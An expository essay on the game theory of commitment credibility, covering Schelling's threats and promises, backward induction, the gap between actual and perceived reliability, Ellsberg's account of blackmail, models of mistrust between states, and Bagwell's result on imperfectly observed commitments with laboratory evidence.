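# The credibility of commitments that cannot be verified

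## What a commitment is and what makes it believable

A commitment is a promise to act in a stated way later, even if another act would then be more attractive. States commit to defending allies, borrowers to repaying loans, and AI developers to holding back a system until they have tested it. A commitment matters mainly because other people decide what to do now based on whether they expect it to be kept, which they often cannot check. Its credibility is the probability an observer assigns to its being kept, which may differ from the actual probability. How commitments gain or lose credibility is a question for game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide.

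In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) built a theory of bargaining on the paradox that a party can sometimes gain power over an adversary by limiting its own freedom to act. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, from reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. Most game theorists of the 1950s used models that assumed parties could make binding agreements. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces much of the later change in approach to Schelling. He quotes John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, two of the theorists who carried it through, as crediting Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on whether a party can commit itself firmly.

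### Threats, promises, warnings and assurances

A threat commits its maker to harm another party if that party acts against the maker's wishes, and a promise commits its maker to benefit or spare that party if it complies. Slantchev (2014) points out in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, that a threat burdens its maker when it fails, because the maker must then carry it out, while a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, because the maker must then deliver. In either case, the maker will be tempted not to follow through.

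Some statements sound like threats and promises but involve no such temptation. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is reporting what she would want to do anyway. Schelling suggests the word "warning" for this, and keeps "threat" for something like announcing that she will shoot him. The friendly counterpart of a warning is an assurance: a shopkeeper who tells a customer that he will open on Saturday reports a plan that his own profit already supports. (Scholars of international relations use the word differently. In *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* an assurance is an attempt to convince an adversary that a state will not attack if the adversary does not challenge it. In the terms used here that is a promise whenever the state would be tempted to attack all the same.)

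The wording of a remark does not settle whether it is a threat. In *Is that a threat?*, Schiller distinguishes conditional, categorical and covert threats and argues that all of them have an underlying conditional structure, so a menacing remark without an "if" may still be a threat.

Listeners may also doubt warnings and assurances, because they may not know what the speaker wants. In those cases, the speaker only has to show evidence of their existing preferences. When someone makes a threat or a promise, honest evidence of their existing preferences makes it less believable.

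### Reasoning backwards from the last move

A two-move game, which Slantchev uses to represent a crisis between two states, shows why. Player 1 first chooses whether to escalate or hold back. Player 2 sees that choice and then chooses between the same two options. The numbers measure how much each side values each outcome.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Worth to player 1 | Worth to player 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
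| escalates | escalates | −5 | −5 |
| escalates | holds back | 1 | −1 |
| holds back | escalates | −1 | 1 |
| holds back | holds back | 0 | 0 |

Suppose player 2 threatens beforehand to escalate if player 1 escalates, and promises to hold back if player 1 holds back. Game theorists work out whether player 1 should believe the threat and the promise by backward induction, which means reasoning from the last move to the first.

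If player 1 has escalated, player 2 gets −5 by escalating and −1 by backing down, so it backs down, and the threat is empty. If player 1 has held back, player 2 gets 1 by escalating and 0 by holding back, so it escalates, and the promise is empty too. A player 1 who knows these payoffs and takes player 2 to be rational assigns zero probability to player 2 carrying out either the threat or the promise. Player 1 therefore expects 1 from escalating and −1 from holding back, so it escalates. Player 2 ends up with −1, just as it would have without the announcement, when mutual restraint would have given it 0.

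The empty threat can be part of a Nash equilibrium, an older test which requires only that no player can gain by changing its own plan alone. Suppose player 1 plans to hold back and player 2 plans to escalate whatever happens. Player 1 has no reason to change its plan, because it gets −1 by holding back and would get −5 by escalating. Player 2 has no reason to change either, because player 1 never escalates and so player 2 never has to bear the cost of escalating in response. Selten ruled out such threats with a stricter condition called subgame perfection, which requires every plan to remain a best reply at every point in the game, including points the players never reach.

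All this assumes that players care only about the payoffs in the table, which is not always true of people. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, an unfinished draft, study a similar game played for real money. The first player can take $7 and leave the second $13, or grab $17 and leave $3, and the second can respond to a grab by reducing both payoffs to zero. Backward induction predicts a grab and no punishment, whatever the second player has said. Their model adds anger. A second player who expected $13 and can now get at most $3 has a frustration of 10, and values accepting at 3 − θ × 10 × 17, where 17 is the first player's take and θ measures how much the second player wants to vent the frustration by hurting the first. Punishing is worth 0, so it is the better choice once θ exceeds 3/170, or about 0.018. A second player who expected the grab has no frustration and accepts.

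In this model, a threat can work just by changing what both players expect. Dufwenberg and colleagues report that messages in their experiment did shift beliefs and led to more costly punishment, so it is too strong to claim that talk changes nothing among real people. But punishing costs the second player only $3 here, so the result is weak evidence about threats that would ruin whoever made them if carried out.

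### Ways of binding oneself

Player 2 had no reason to act on its announcement later. Schelling treats a commitment, in general, as a penalty that a party visibly and irrevocably attaches to every course except the one it has announced. In the crisis game, carrying out the threat leaves player 2 worse off by 4 than backing down, so the threat becomes worth carrying out if the penalty for backing down is larger than 4. Keeping the promise leaves whoever made it worse off by only 1 than breaking it, so a penalty slightly above 1 is enough.

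Once player 2 has committed to the threat, player 1 gets −5 if it escalates and −1 if it does not. Player 1 therefore holds back, and player 2 escalates and gets 1, so player 2 has no reason to make the promise. But if player 1 loses only 0.5 when both escalate, the threat alone fails, because player 1 would rather escalate and lose 0.5 than hold back and lose 1. Player 2 must then commit to the promise as well, so that player 1 gets 0 by holding back. Schelling's example is the hunt for spies, where relentless pursuit will not bring them in unless the authorities also promise immunity to those who come forward.

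He describes several ways of creating the penalty, or something that does the same job:

- Removing one's own options. A driver who is going too fast to stop leaves the other driver to give way. Slantchev adds the case of Hernán Cortés, who beached his ships in Mexico so that his soldiers could not retreat.
- Contracting with a third party. A buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 wants to pay no more than $16,000, so he makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. At $16,001 the house would cost him $21,001 in all. He really would walk away, and a seller who sees the bet can believe it.
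- Using an agent with different incentives. A motorist may not think it worth suing after an accident. An insurance company has future claims to think of, and its threat to sue carries more weight.
- Staking a reputation, so that going back on one's word costs something in later dealings.

None of these is certain to hold. The seller of the house can find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet, warning that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will get nothing. Schelling observes that the contract has then only moved the bargaining to a different person, who may or may not be harder to reach.

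Promises need these devices as much as threats do, which explains his remark about company law. Textbooks list two legal privileges of corporations: the right to sue and the "right" to be sued. The right to be sued gives a company the power to make a promise. Without it, the company would find it hard to borrow or sign a contract, because its partners could not take it to court if it failed to perform. The right looks like a liability once a lawsuit arrives, but the company needed it to make the deal.

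When someone cannot bind himself to a promise, both sides lose. Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner, and a prisoner who would gladly swear never to identify him. Both want the oath to be binding, but they may find no way to make it so.

A promise also differs from a threat in that the person who receives it can release its maker from it without harm, whereas a threat would be worthless if its target could cancel it.

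### Observable, verifiable, enforceable

A lawsuit works only if a court can find out what happened. Economists distinguish between commitments that are observable, verifiable and enforceable. Suppose a painter promises a homeowner two coats of paint. His performance is observable if she can see how many coats he applies. A breach is verifiable if a third party, such as a court, can establish it from more than her word, perhaps from a film of the work or an expert's measurement of the paint's thickness. The commitment is enforceable only if someone can impose a penalty for breach. If the painter has no money or property, the homeowner may win her case and collect nothing.

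The parties may be able to observe performance that a court cannot verify, and even verifiable performance may not be enforceable. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, start from the fact that the parties to a contract often cannot describe future circumstances precisely enough for an outsider, such as a court, to verify later which ones occurred. Their contract therefore leaves gaps, however well they understand each other.

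### Hidden undertakings and hidden performance

Secrecy can prevent an observer from telling whether a party ever made a commitment, or whether the party later kept it.

The house buyer's difficulty is proving that he has committed himself. Everyone will learn the price he pays, but the seller has to be convinced during the negotiation that the bet exists and that no side agreement cancels it. A real constraint is useless or worse if nobody believes in it. Slantchev gives the example of a leader, used to totalitarian government, who refuses to accept that Congress can tie an American president's hands. The president is then bound by the constraint but gains no bargaining advantage from it.

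A voter who sells his vote makes a clear promise, but the secret ballot prevents the buyer from checking whether he kept it. Schelling lists other promises with the same problem: an employee agrees not to steal from the stockroom, a teacher agrees to keep politics out of class, or a country agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible". Punishment does little to enforce such promises, because enforcement requires both an authority that can punish and a way to tell when punishment is due. Schelling notes that even guaranteed penalties could not enforce a disarmament agreement if nobody could detect a breach.

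The remedy depends on whether the undertaking or its performance is hidden. A party with a hidden undertaking must show what binds it, by producing the signed bet or publishing the law that limits it. When performance is hidden, the parties can tie the bargain to something visible that only approximates what they care about. The briber pays if his candidate wins, and the employer pays the salesman for sales because effort is hard to see. The reward then also depends on luck and other people's actions. A commitment that stakes a reputation is vulnerable to both problems because, as Schelling remarks, it requires both the original position and the final outcome to be public.

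### Types and Bayes' rule

In the crisis game, player 1 knew player 2's preferences exactly. Observers rarely know this much, so game theorists assume that a party may be one of several types. A type is a set of private characteristics, such as the party's true preferences, and others know only how probable each type is. Harsanyi developed the general theory of games with types in 1967–68.

In an example from Slantchev, a challenger threatens to attack a defender if the defender resists. Backing down is worth −10 to the challenger. Attacking is worth −1 to a tough challenger, which would therefore attack, and −12 to a weak one, which would back down. The defender gets −10 by giving in, 10 by resisting a weak challenger and −15 by resisting a tough one. If the defender believes the challenger is tough with probability t, resisting is worth 10(1 − t) − 15t, or 10 − 25t, on average. This is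 better than −10 when t is below 0.8, so the threat succeeds only if the defender is at least 80 per cent sure that the challenger is tough.

Bayes' rule gives the way to revise such a probability when evidence comes in: multiply the prior probability of each type by the chance that this type would have produced the evidence, then divide by the total. Suppose the defender, having received the challenge, thinks the two types equally likely. It then sees the challenger mobilise reserves, which (to pick some figures) tough challengers do 90 per cent of the time and weak ones 20 per cent. The probability of toughness becomes

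(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82,

and the defender gives in. The size of the revision depends on the ratio of 90 to 20. Had weak challengers mobilised just as often as tough ones, the answer would have been 0.5 again, however impressive the mobilisation looked.

Slantchev notes that tough parties may have no way to distinguish themselves from weak ones. This can badly hurt a tough challenger. If the probability that the challenger is tough is 0.5, the defender resists, and a tough challenger attacks as threatened. The challenger then gets −1 and the defender −15. If the defender had believed the threat, the challenger would have got 10 and the defender −10.

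## Reliability and perceived reliability as two separate quantities

The tough challenger in Slantchev's example was certain to attack but failed to frighten a defender who thought the chance was only one in two. Reliability, r, is the actual probability that a party will do what it committed to do when the occasion comes. Perceived reliability, p, is the probability an observer assigns to this, which is the commitment's credibility to that observer. The tough challenger had an r of 1 and a p of 0.5. A weak challenger sending the same message would also have had a p of 0.5, but with an r of 0.

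Schelling distinguished reliability from perceived reliability, though without formal notation. He wrote that a threat's efficacy "depends on the credulity of the other party", and that a negotiator who ties his own hands must also persuade the other party that he has done so. This is usually easier when the commitment is real, because true things are easier to prove than false ones. A man can prove that he is healthy by calling on a reputable doctor, and prove his costs by opening audited books. This is why the house buyer in his example makes a real bet with a third party instead of just claiming to have made one.

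Schelling also imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. A buyer who says "$16,000, cross my heart" has made a final offer, and he wins unless the seller has already shouted "$19,000, cross my heart". If they bargain by post, each may send a final offer before receiving the other's, and then there is no sale. Everyone in this culture has an r of 1 and everyone knows it, so only timing and delivery matter.

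He then supposes that only some people belong to the cult for which the oath "is (or is believed to be)" binding. When everyone knows who belongs, members can commit themselves, but a non-member who names a price is only haggling. The words in brackets also allow for mistakes about membership. If the seller mistakes a non-member for a member, the non-member gets the house for $16,000, just as a member would. A member mistaken for a non-member is in trouble, because the seller waits for a higher offer that the member cannot make.

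Dufwenberg and colleagues complain that Schelling, and a later formal version of his ideas, assume either the threatener's power to commit or "the credulity of others". This seems fair. The oath in Schelling's story works because he stipulates that people believe it. He admits in a footnote that the real world has no simple, universal way to make such commitments, and that it is mainly an empirical question who can make them and how sure they can be that the other side will appreciate them.

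### What the opponent decides and what happens next

A small model separates the work that p does from the work that r does. Suppose an opponent is considering an act that someone has threatened to punish. The act is worth G to the opponent if no punishment follows and costs it L if punishment does follow, and holding back is worth nothing. An opponent who expects punishment with probability p values the act at (1 − p)G − pL. This is positive when p is below

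G / (G + L).

With G = 20 and L = 80, the threshold is 20/100, or 0.2. The opponent acts if p is 0.15, because the expected value of acting is 17 − 12 = 5, but not if p is 0.25, because the expected value is then 15 − 20 = −5.

For a promise, think of a supplier whom a customer asks to ship goods on credit. The supplier gains B if the customer pays and loses C if he does not, so shipping is worth pB − (1 − p)C. The supplier should accept only when p is above

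C / (B + C).

With B = 10 and C = 40, the threshold is 40/50, or 0.8. Someone who gives even odds on a party keeping its word would therefore be deterred by its threat but turn down its promise. This difference comes from the stakes. If the supplier stood to gain 40 and lose 10, it would accept the promise at any p above 0.2.

Neither threshold contains r. The opponent would like to know r but can only act on an estimate of it. Once the opponent has acted, r determines how often punishment follows, so the act's actual average payoff is (1 − r)G − rL.

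A harsher punishment lowers the threshold. If L rises from 80 to 800, the threshold falls to 20/820, or about 0.024. Schelling concludes that a threat cannot be too large for deterrence, since one large enough to succeed never has to be carried out. The one exception is that the target may find the threat too awful to be real and ignore it. Drivers might not believe they would be imprisoned for overtime parking. In the model, increasing L can reduce p, and the larger threat fails if p drops below 0.024.

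A threat may need to come with a promise not to punish an opponent that holds back, as in the hunt for spies. Schelling applies this to nuclear weapons, arguing that a state that expects to be destroyed anyway gains nothing by behaving well. Let s be the probability that the opponent assigns to being punished even if it holds back. Holding back is then worth −sL, and the opponent acts whenever p is below (G + sL) / (G + L). Raising s from 0 to 0.3 raises this threshold from 0.2 to 0.44, so a threat that the opponent believes with probability 0.4 no longer deters it.

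### High and low values of each

In the table, r and p are each either 0.9 or 0.1, and the stakes are the same as above. Each entry is what the recipient gets on average, calculated from the true r.

| r | p | Threat (G = 20, L = 80) | Promise (B = 10, C = 40) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Holds back: 0 | Accepts: +5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Acts and is usually punished: −70 | Refuses: 0, where accepting would have brought +5 |
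| 0.1 | 0.9 | Holds back: 0, where acting would have brought +10 | Accepts and is usually cheated: −35 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Acts and usually escapes: +10 | Refuses: 0, where accepting would have brought −35 |

A reliable threat that nobody believes is the worst case for the target, and often for the threatener, who must carry out a punishment he hoped only to announce. Slantchev finds an extreme example in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. The Soviet Union has built a device that will contaminate the entire atmosphere if an atomic explosion occurs on Soviet territory. The device is perfectly reliable, but it has no deterrent effect because the Soviets have not told the Americans about it.

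Disbelief can still help a target if it comes before the threatener has committed himself. Schelling notes that a person who visibly cannot believe threats may persuade others that threatening him is a waste of effort. After the commitment, the same disbelief hurts both of them.

When a promise is reliable but nobody believes it, the harm is harder to see. The kidnapper keeps holding a prisoner who really would have kept his oath of silence, and the supplier never earns the 5 that an honest customer would have brought. Nobody breaks a promise, so there may be no evidence that anyone made a mistake.

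When p is high and r is low, the threatener is bluffing successfully. The opponent gives up an act worth 10 on average and may never learn that it could have gone ahead. Slantchev recalls Khrushchev telling the Americans that Soviet rockets would fly automatically if fighting broke out over Berlin. The statement could influence American policy whether or not it was true. People who believe an unreliable promise fare much worse, because they hand over the goods and then lose 35 on average.

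### Why believed threats go untested

Schelling writes of threats, "The more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment." This holds if the opponent can see how certain fulfilment is, so that perceived reliability (p) rises with actual reliability (r). If p stays at 0.1, raising r only means that more opponents suffer the punishment.

When p is high, the opponent holds back and the threatener never has to show what he would have done. A promise works the other way round, because the person who believes it goes ahead, and the promiser must then keep it or break it. Slantchev makes the parallel point that threats burden their makers when they fail, and promises when they succeed. The difference also affects what anyone can learn from the past. If everyone believes a threat, one would expect twenty years of peace whether the threatener has an r of 0.9 or is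 bluffing. The cases that do reveal what a threatener would do come disproportionately from opponents who doubted him.

Relying on a party's promises reveals its reliability only if someone can see whether it keeps them. Let q be the probability that a breach becomes known to those who could react to it. Suppose a party keeps its promises with probability r = 0.1, q is 0.2, and people rely on its promises a hundred times. It breaks 90 of them, and 18 of those breaches become known. An observer who counts every other promise as kept will estimate the party's reliability at 0.82, just above the threshold of 0.8, and will go on accepting its promises. A supplier who checks his bank account would soon notice missed payments, but the error could persist where the harm is slow or hard to trace. An observer who knew q could correct the count by dividing 18 by 0.2, which gives the true figure of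 90 breaches.

Believed threats usually go untested, but accidents are an exception. *Cuban Missile Crisis Brinkmanship* (2023) recommends keeping threats small because a threat may fail to persuade or the punishment may happen by mistake. Without these risks, there would seem to be no upper limit to a threat's size, since a successful threat never has to be carried out. If no smaller threat is available, the strategist can scale down a large one by arranging in advance that defiance will lead to disaster with a probability below one. In the model, a punishment of 800 that follows one time in ten makes defiance worth 18 − 80 = −62 to the opponent, who holds back even though r and p are only 0.1. A low r therefore does not by itself make a threat a bluff, since the opponent here judges the risk accurately and is still deterred by it.

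Slantchev describes a practical version of the problem, which arose with the American bombers that flew towards their targets during Cold War crises. If they had needed an order to turn back, a broken radio could have started a war. Under the fail-safe protocol, they waited at fixed points outside Soviet territory and went home unless they received an explicit order to attack. This made an accidental war less likely but retaliation less reliable, since an enemy who cut communications might stop the order to retaliate.

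### Ellsberg's account of blackmail

Daniel Ellsberg worked on the same problem as an analyst at the RAND Corporation. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, his March 1959 lecture (reprinted as Ellsberg 1968), treats blackmail and deterrence as one activity. In both, the victim chooses whether to resist or comply, and the threatener chooses whether to accept the outcome or punish. Deterrence theory's idea of a "critical risk", the highest probability of punishment at which the victim would still resist, goes back to his work. In the model above, the critical risk is G / (G + L), and the threatener tries to raise p above it.

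Ellsberg lists four main ways of making a costly threat plausible enough:

- The threatener binds himself irrevocably.
- He puts up a forfeit that he will lose if he does not punish.
- He makes the victim unsure what it would be rational for him to do.
- He appears to be irrational or, as with Hitler, actually is.

Binding oneself and putting up a forfeit change r, and also p if the victim can see them. Creating uncertainty and acting irrational can raise p without changing r. With a critical risk of 0.2, the victim need not think punishment is likely, so a modest doubt about the threatener's good sense may be enough. In Schelling's example, a man knocks on a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Schelling adds a subtler pretence, in which the threatener acts as though he wrongly believes that punishing will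 do him little harm.

Ellsberg concludes that successful blackmail is an art, since the payoffs and risks are subjective estimates. The threatener has to guess both the victim's critical risk and the victim's p. If the victim values the forbidden act at 60 but the threatener assumes 20, the critical risk is 60/140, or about 0.43, and a victim who thinks the threat has a 0.3 probability of being carried out will resist. A failed threat is therefore poor evidence that the victim thought it was a bluff.

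*Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (MAD is mutually assured destruction) puts critical risk, and the related idea of a state's resolve, into a bargaining game between nuclear powers that have incomplete information about each other. The paper compares this model with earlier accounts that left parts of the game unspecified. Several of those accounts had concluded that the state with the greatest resolve would prevail, which the paper lists among their inconsistencies. Resolve belongs with actual reliability, r, and an adversary can respond only to what it believes about that resolve.

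It is also hard to say what p means. Decision theorists usually derive a person's probabilities from the bets she would accept. *Assessing Strategic Risk* argues that this standard method does not apply to an adversary's choices, and offers a different one with its own axioms. The bet itself could cause trouble, since a victim who has bet that her blackmailer will punish her has a new reason to resist, and a blackmailer who hears about the bet is playing a different game. The thresholds above need only some number that represents the opponent's expectations, but that number is hard to measure.

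### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

Models with types connect p to r by assumption. All the players start from the same probabilities for each type, called a common prior, and the modeller usually takes these to be the true frequencies as well. An observer's p is then the average r of the types she cannot tell apart. The defender's p of 0.5 was such an average, and no individual challenger had an r of 0.5.

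Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, use such models to study why states fight when both would prefer peace. Each state acts peacefully or aggressively. Mutual peace is worth 1 to each, mutual aggression is worth 0, and when only one state is aggressive it gets g while the other loses l. A normal state wants to be peaceful if the other is, while a bad state is always aggressive. For example, if g is 0.5, l is 2 and normal states are expected to be peaceful, a normal state that thinks the other is bad with probability m expects (1 − m) − 2m from peace and 0.5(1 − m) from aggression. Peace is better only if m is below 0.2.

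Each side must trust the other enough for either to keep the peace. Suppose everyone knows that state A is normal, but A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B is bad, so A will be aggressive. A normal B knows this and will be aggressive too, although it has no doubts about A's preferences. If A had promised to keep the peace, its reliability would have depended on how much it trusted B. A party's reliability (r) is therefore not always a fixed trait, and one side's low perceived reliability (p) can reduce the other side's r.

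The model distinguishes three kinds of imperfect information. Mistrust is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, such as Sparta's doubt about whether Athenian leaders wanted to dominate the Peloponnese. Misperception is imperfect observation of an adversary's actions. Sparta might have mistaken a junior Athenian commander's rash move for Athenian policy. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the adversary has seen or how far it trusts you, as when Athens builds ships and wrongly thinks Sparta regards this as normal.

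Mistrust and misperception both affect p directly. Misunderstanding concerns a party's knowledge of the p that others assign to it, and it can do lasting damage. In an example with the payoffs above, each state starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that the other is bad, and one peaceful move in ten looks hostile. The states take turns to move first, and each cares only about the current round. Both are in fact normal. The first state moves peacefully, but the second misreads the move. By Bayes' rule, the second state's suspicion rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 0.53, and it turns aggressive.

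The first state sees the aggression but does not know about the misreading. It allows for a possible misreading in either round, so its suspicion is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19), or about 0.37. With these figures, a state will risk a peaceful first move only if its suspicion is below about 0.26. The first state therefore turns aggressive too, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that in such a case the two remain in conflict permanently.

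If both states could see the misreading when it happened, the first would understand why the second had turned hostile. It would keep making peaceful moves until the second read one correctly, and the two would eventually settle into peace. A mistaken p is much easier to correct when the party it concerns knows about it, but governments often do not know. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give the example of Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the US House, which most Americans regarded as consistent with the status quo but China regarded as a significant escalation.

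### Whether rational observers can be wrong on average

A sceptic might object that the gap between reliability and perceived reliability is only noise. Rational observers use all the evidence they have, so they will overestimate some parties and underestimate others, and the errors will cancel out. If so, a theory of commitment could use one probability for both.

Given a correct common prior, beliefs about reliability are accurate on average, but they can still include many costly errors about individuals. Suppose that 70 of 100 customers always pay and 30 never do, and that a supplier cannot tell them apart. She puts the probability of payment at 0.7 for each customer, which is 0.3 too low for the 70 and 0.7 too high for the 30, so the errors sum to zero. But she needs a probability of 0.8 to ship, so she refuses everybody. She is right to refuse, since shipping to all of them would gain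 her 700 and lose her 1,200, but the 70 honest customers go without credit because she cannot distinguish them from the rest. If 85 customers were honest, she would ship to everyone, and 15 would cheat her.

The assumption that the prior is correct is also strong. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that their prior can be read either as the true probability that a state is bad or as the probability that its opponent assigns to this "for whatever reason". Behaviour in the model is the same either way, provided that both sides know the figure, so the theory does not establish that observers are right, even on average. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also cite work that attributes wars to excessive optimism on both sides. If two states each think they have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war that only one can win, at least one of them is wrong, and averaging their estimates of their own chances does not remove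 the error.

Experience sometimes corrects a bad prior. A supplier who thinks that 95 per cent of customers are honest when the true figure is 70 will ship, lose money and revise her opinion, as long as she finds out who cheated her. But if she thinks the figure is 70 when it is really 85, she ships to nobody and sees nothing that could change her mind. The two states trapped in conflict have the same problem, because normal and bad states now behave alike, so neither learns anything new from further aggression.

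With threats, the opposite error persists. An opponent who underestimates how reliably someone carries out threats will sooner or later be punished and learn better, while one who overestimates it holds back and never finds out. Experience therefore tends to correct neither undeserved distrust of promises nor undeserved belief in threats.

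## Commitments an opponent cannot observe

A commitment cannot influence an opponent who does not know about it. In *Dr. Strangelove*, nobody has told the Americans about the doomsday device, so they keep making decisions based on the risks they already knew about. Its builders have given up the option of not retaliating and gained nothing in return. Schelling calls a commitment "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other party can fully see and understand it.

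In the film, the Soviets plan to announce the device a few days after switching it on, and the disaster happens before they do. They could have announced it before switching it on, but an early announcement gives an opponent time to act before the threat is real.

The Soviet Union later built a real but less automatic system, Perimeter, which went into service in the 1980s. It would have let a small crew in a protected bunker order a retaliatory launch after an attack killed the country's leaders. The government kept it secret, so it could not have frightened Americans who did not know about it. It may still have been useful at home, since leaders who trust such a system have less reason to launch missiles on a doubtful warning.

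Disclosing a hidden commitment is risky because an opponent who learns enough about a device to believe in it may also learn how to disable it. The opponent may also avoid receiving the message. Schelling observes that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer who is never at home, and that someone who makes himself unreachable before a threat is made may deter the other side from making it.

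### Bagwell's result

Even an opponent who receives the message may receive it with slight errors. Economists have known since Heinrich von Stackelberg's work in 1934 that a firm can gain by committing to an output before its rival chooses. Bagwell (1995) pointed out in *Commitment and observability in games* that this argument assumes that one party moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. He relaxed only the second assumption.

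In his example, a leader and a follower each choose S or C. Turocy (2016) works through this example by computer in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*.

| Leader | Follower | Worth to leader | Worth to follower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S | S | 5 | 2 |
| S | C | 3 | 1 |
| C | S | 6 | 3 |
| C | C | 4 | 4 |

If the players choose at the same time, the leader does better with C whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and also chooses C, so each gets 4. If the leader goes first and the follower sees his choice, she does better by matching it. The leader then gets 5 from S and only 4 from C, so he commits to S.

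Suppose the follower sees the leader's choice correctly 99 times in 100 and sees the opposite choice otherwise. If she is certain he will choose S, she will treat any sighting of C as an error, because under Bayes' rule a prior probability of 1 stays at 1 whatever she sees. She therefore always replies with S. But then the leader can get 6 by switching to C, so her expectation was wrong. The only stable plans are for the leader to choose C and the follower to reply with C whatever she sees, which gives each of them 4. The same argument holds if she makes only one error in a million.

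The follower cannot revise p in response to evidence. If nothing the leader does will change her mind, he has no reason to choose S.

### Doubt about the leader

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's claim depends on considering only pure strategies, in which each party follows one plan with certainty. In a mixed strategy, a party chooses between plans with fixed probabilities. They showed that when the noise is small, Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium whose outcome is close to the one with perfect observation.

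With 1 per cent errors, the leader in this equilibrium chooses S with probability 0.99. When the follower sees C, either he chose S and she misread it (0.99 × 0.01) or he chose C and she read it correctly (0.01 × 0.99). These cases are equally likely, and her better reply is to match his more likely choice, so she is indifferent between S and C. She plays S about 49 per cent of the time when she sees C, and always when she sees S. The leader then gets about 4.99 from either choice, so he has no reason to change his probabilities.

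Turocy finds three equilibria at this accuracy: Bagwell's, the one just described, and a third in which the leader chooses S only 1 per cent of the time and gets about 4.01. The equilibrium with a high chance of S exists as long as the follower sees the leader's choice correctly at least three times in four. At that limit it still gives the leader 4.5, but at any lower accuracy his payoff drops straight to 4.

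Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) extended the analysis to many players in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*. Noise can still eliminate particular outcomes, but at least one outcome of the noiseless game approximately survives unless the payoffs are specially chosen.

Theorists disagree about which equilibrium people would reach. Van Damme and Hurkens propose a selection theory that picks the equilibrium favouring the leader. In *Loss of Commitment*, Schlag and Oechsler modelled players who learn or evolve over time. Only one of the processes they studied always led to the leader's preferred equilibrium. In typical cases, the players ended up at C and C.

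Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) argue in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* that a real follower, unlike Bagwell's, always has some doubt about the leader's preferences or rationality, so she gains by looking. If she will respond to what she sees, the leader has a reason to show her S.

A small addition to the example supports them. Suppose 2 per cent of leaders always choose S out of habit, 2 per cent always choose C, and the rest choose whatever pays. Each choice is then made more often than it is reported in error, so the follower should trust what she sees whatever the ordinary leaders do. An ordinary leader gets 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 3 = 4.98 from S and 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 6 = 4.02 from C, so he chooses S every time. With 5 per cent errors, a follower who expected S from the ordinary leaders would again dismiss a sighting of C. Bagwell's argument therefore seems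 most relevant where misreadings are more common than unexpected choices.

It weakens the commitment less if the follower sometimes fails to see the leader's choice than if she sometimes misreads it. Suppose she sees the choice perfectly 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise sees nothing and assumes S. The leader gets 5 from S and 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8 from C, so he chooses S and her assumption is correct. With these payoffs, the commitment holds as long as she sees the choice at least half the time.

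A follower who has to pay to observe the leader's move may not bother, since she thinks she already knows what it is. Morgan and Várdy show in *The Fragility of Commitment* that in many standard games, a small cost of observing leaves the payoffs exactly as if the follower could see nothing. They also find that the leader's advantage returns if players are imperfectly rational. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) studies contests in which the second party can choose how precise a signal to buy, and finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the advantage.

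### What people did in the laboratory

In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested Bagwell's prediction on economics students in Berlin. The payoffs had the same structure as Bagwell's, and the players changed opponents every round. In one group of 40, followers saw the leader's choice directly. In the other two groups, each leader hid his choice in an envelope and drew a numbered chip, which determined whether the follower got a true or a false report.

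| Chance of a false report | Leaders choosing S, round 1 | Leaders choosing S, round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1 per cent | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10 per cent | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Another 11 leaders played ten rounds with 10 per cent noise. Three chose S in the first round and nine in the last.

Followers who received a report of S answered with C only 16 times out of 212, whereas in Bagwell's pure-strategy equilibrium they would have ignored the reports and always chosen C. They trusted the reports, and leaders learned to rely on that. Oddly, more leaders ended up choosing S with slight noise than with none. Huck and Müller suspect this was partly because the students in the noiseless group got bored.

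This is fairly strong evidence against the pure-strategy prediction for experienced players, at least when the stakes are a few Deutschmarks and the experimenter announces the error rate. In the first round with 10 per cent noise, players behaved more as Bagwell predicted, so a party whose moves are hard to see may still lose its advantage if it deals with an opponent only once. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that in experiments by Morgan and Várdy, the leader kept its advantage when observation cost little and lost it when observation cost a lot.

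### Commitments known from a few samples

Sometimes an opponent can observe only a short record of past behaviour. An attacker who watches an airport for a week sees some of the patrols but not the rule that produces them, and the rule may be deliberately random. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004) show in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* that a leader who can commit to a random strategy whose odds the opponent knows does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game with simultaneous moves.

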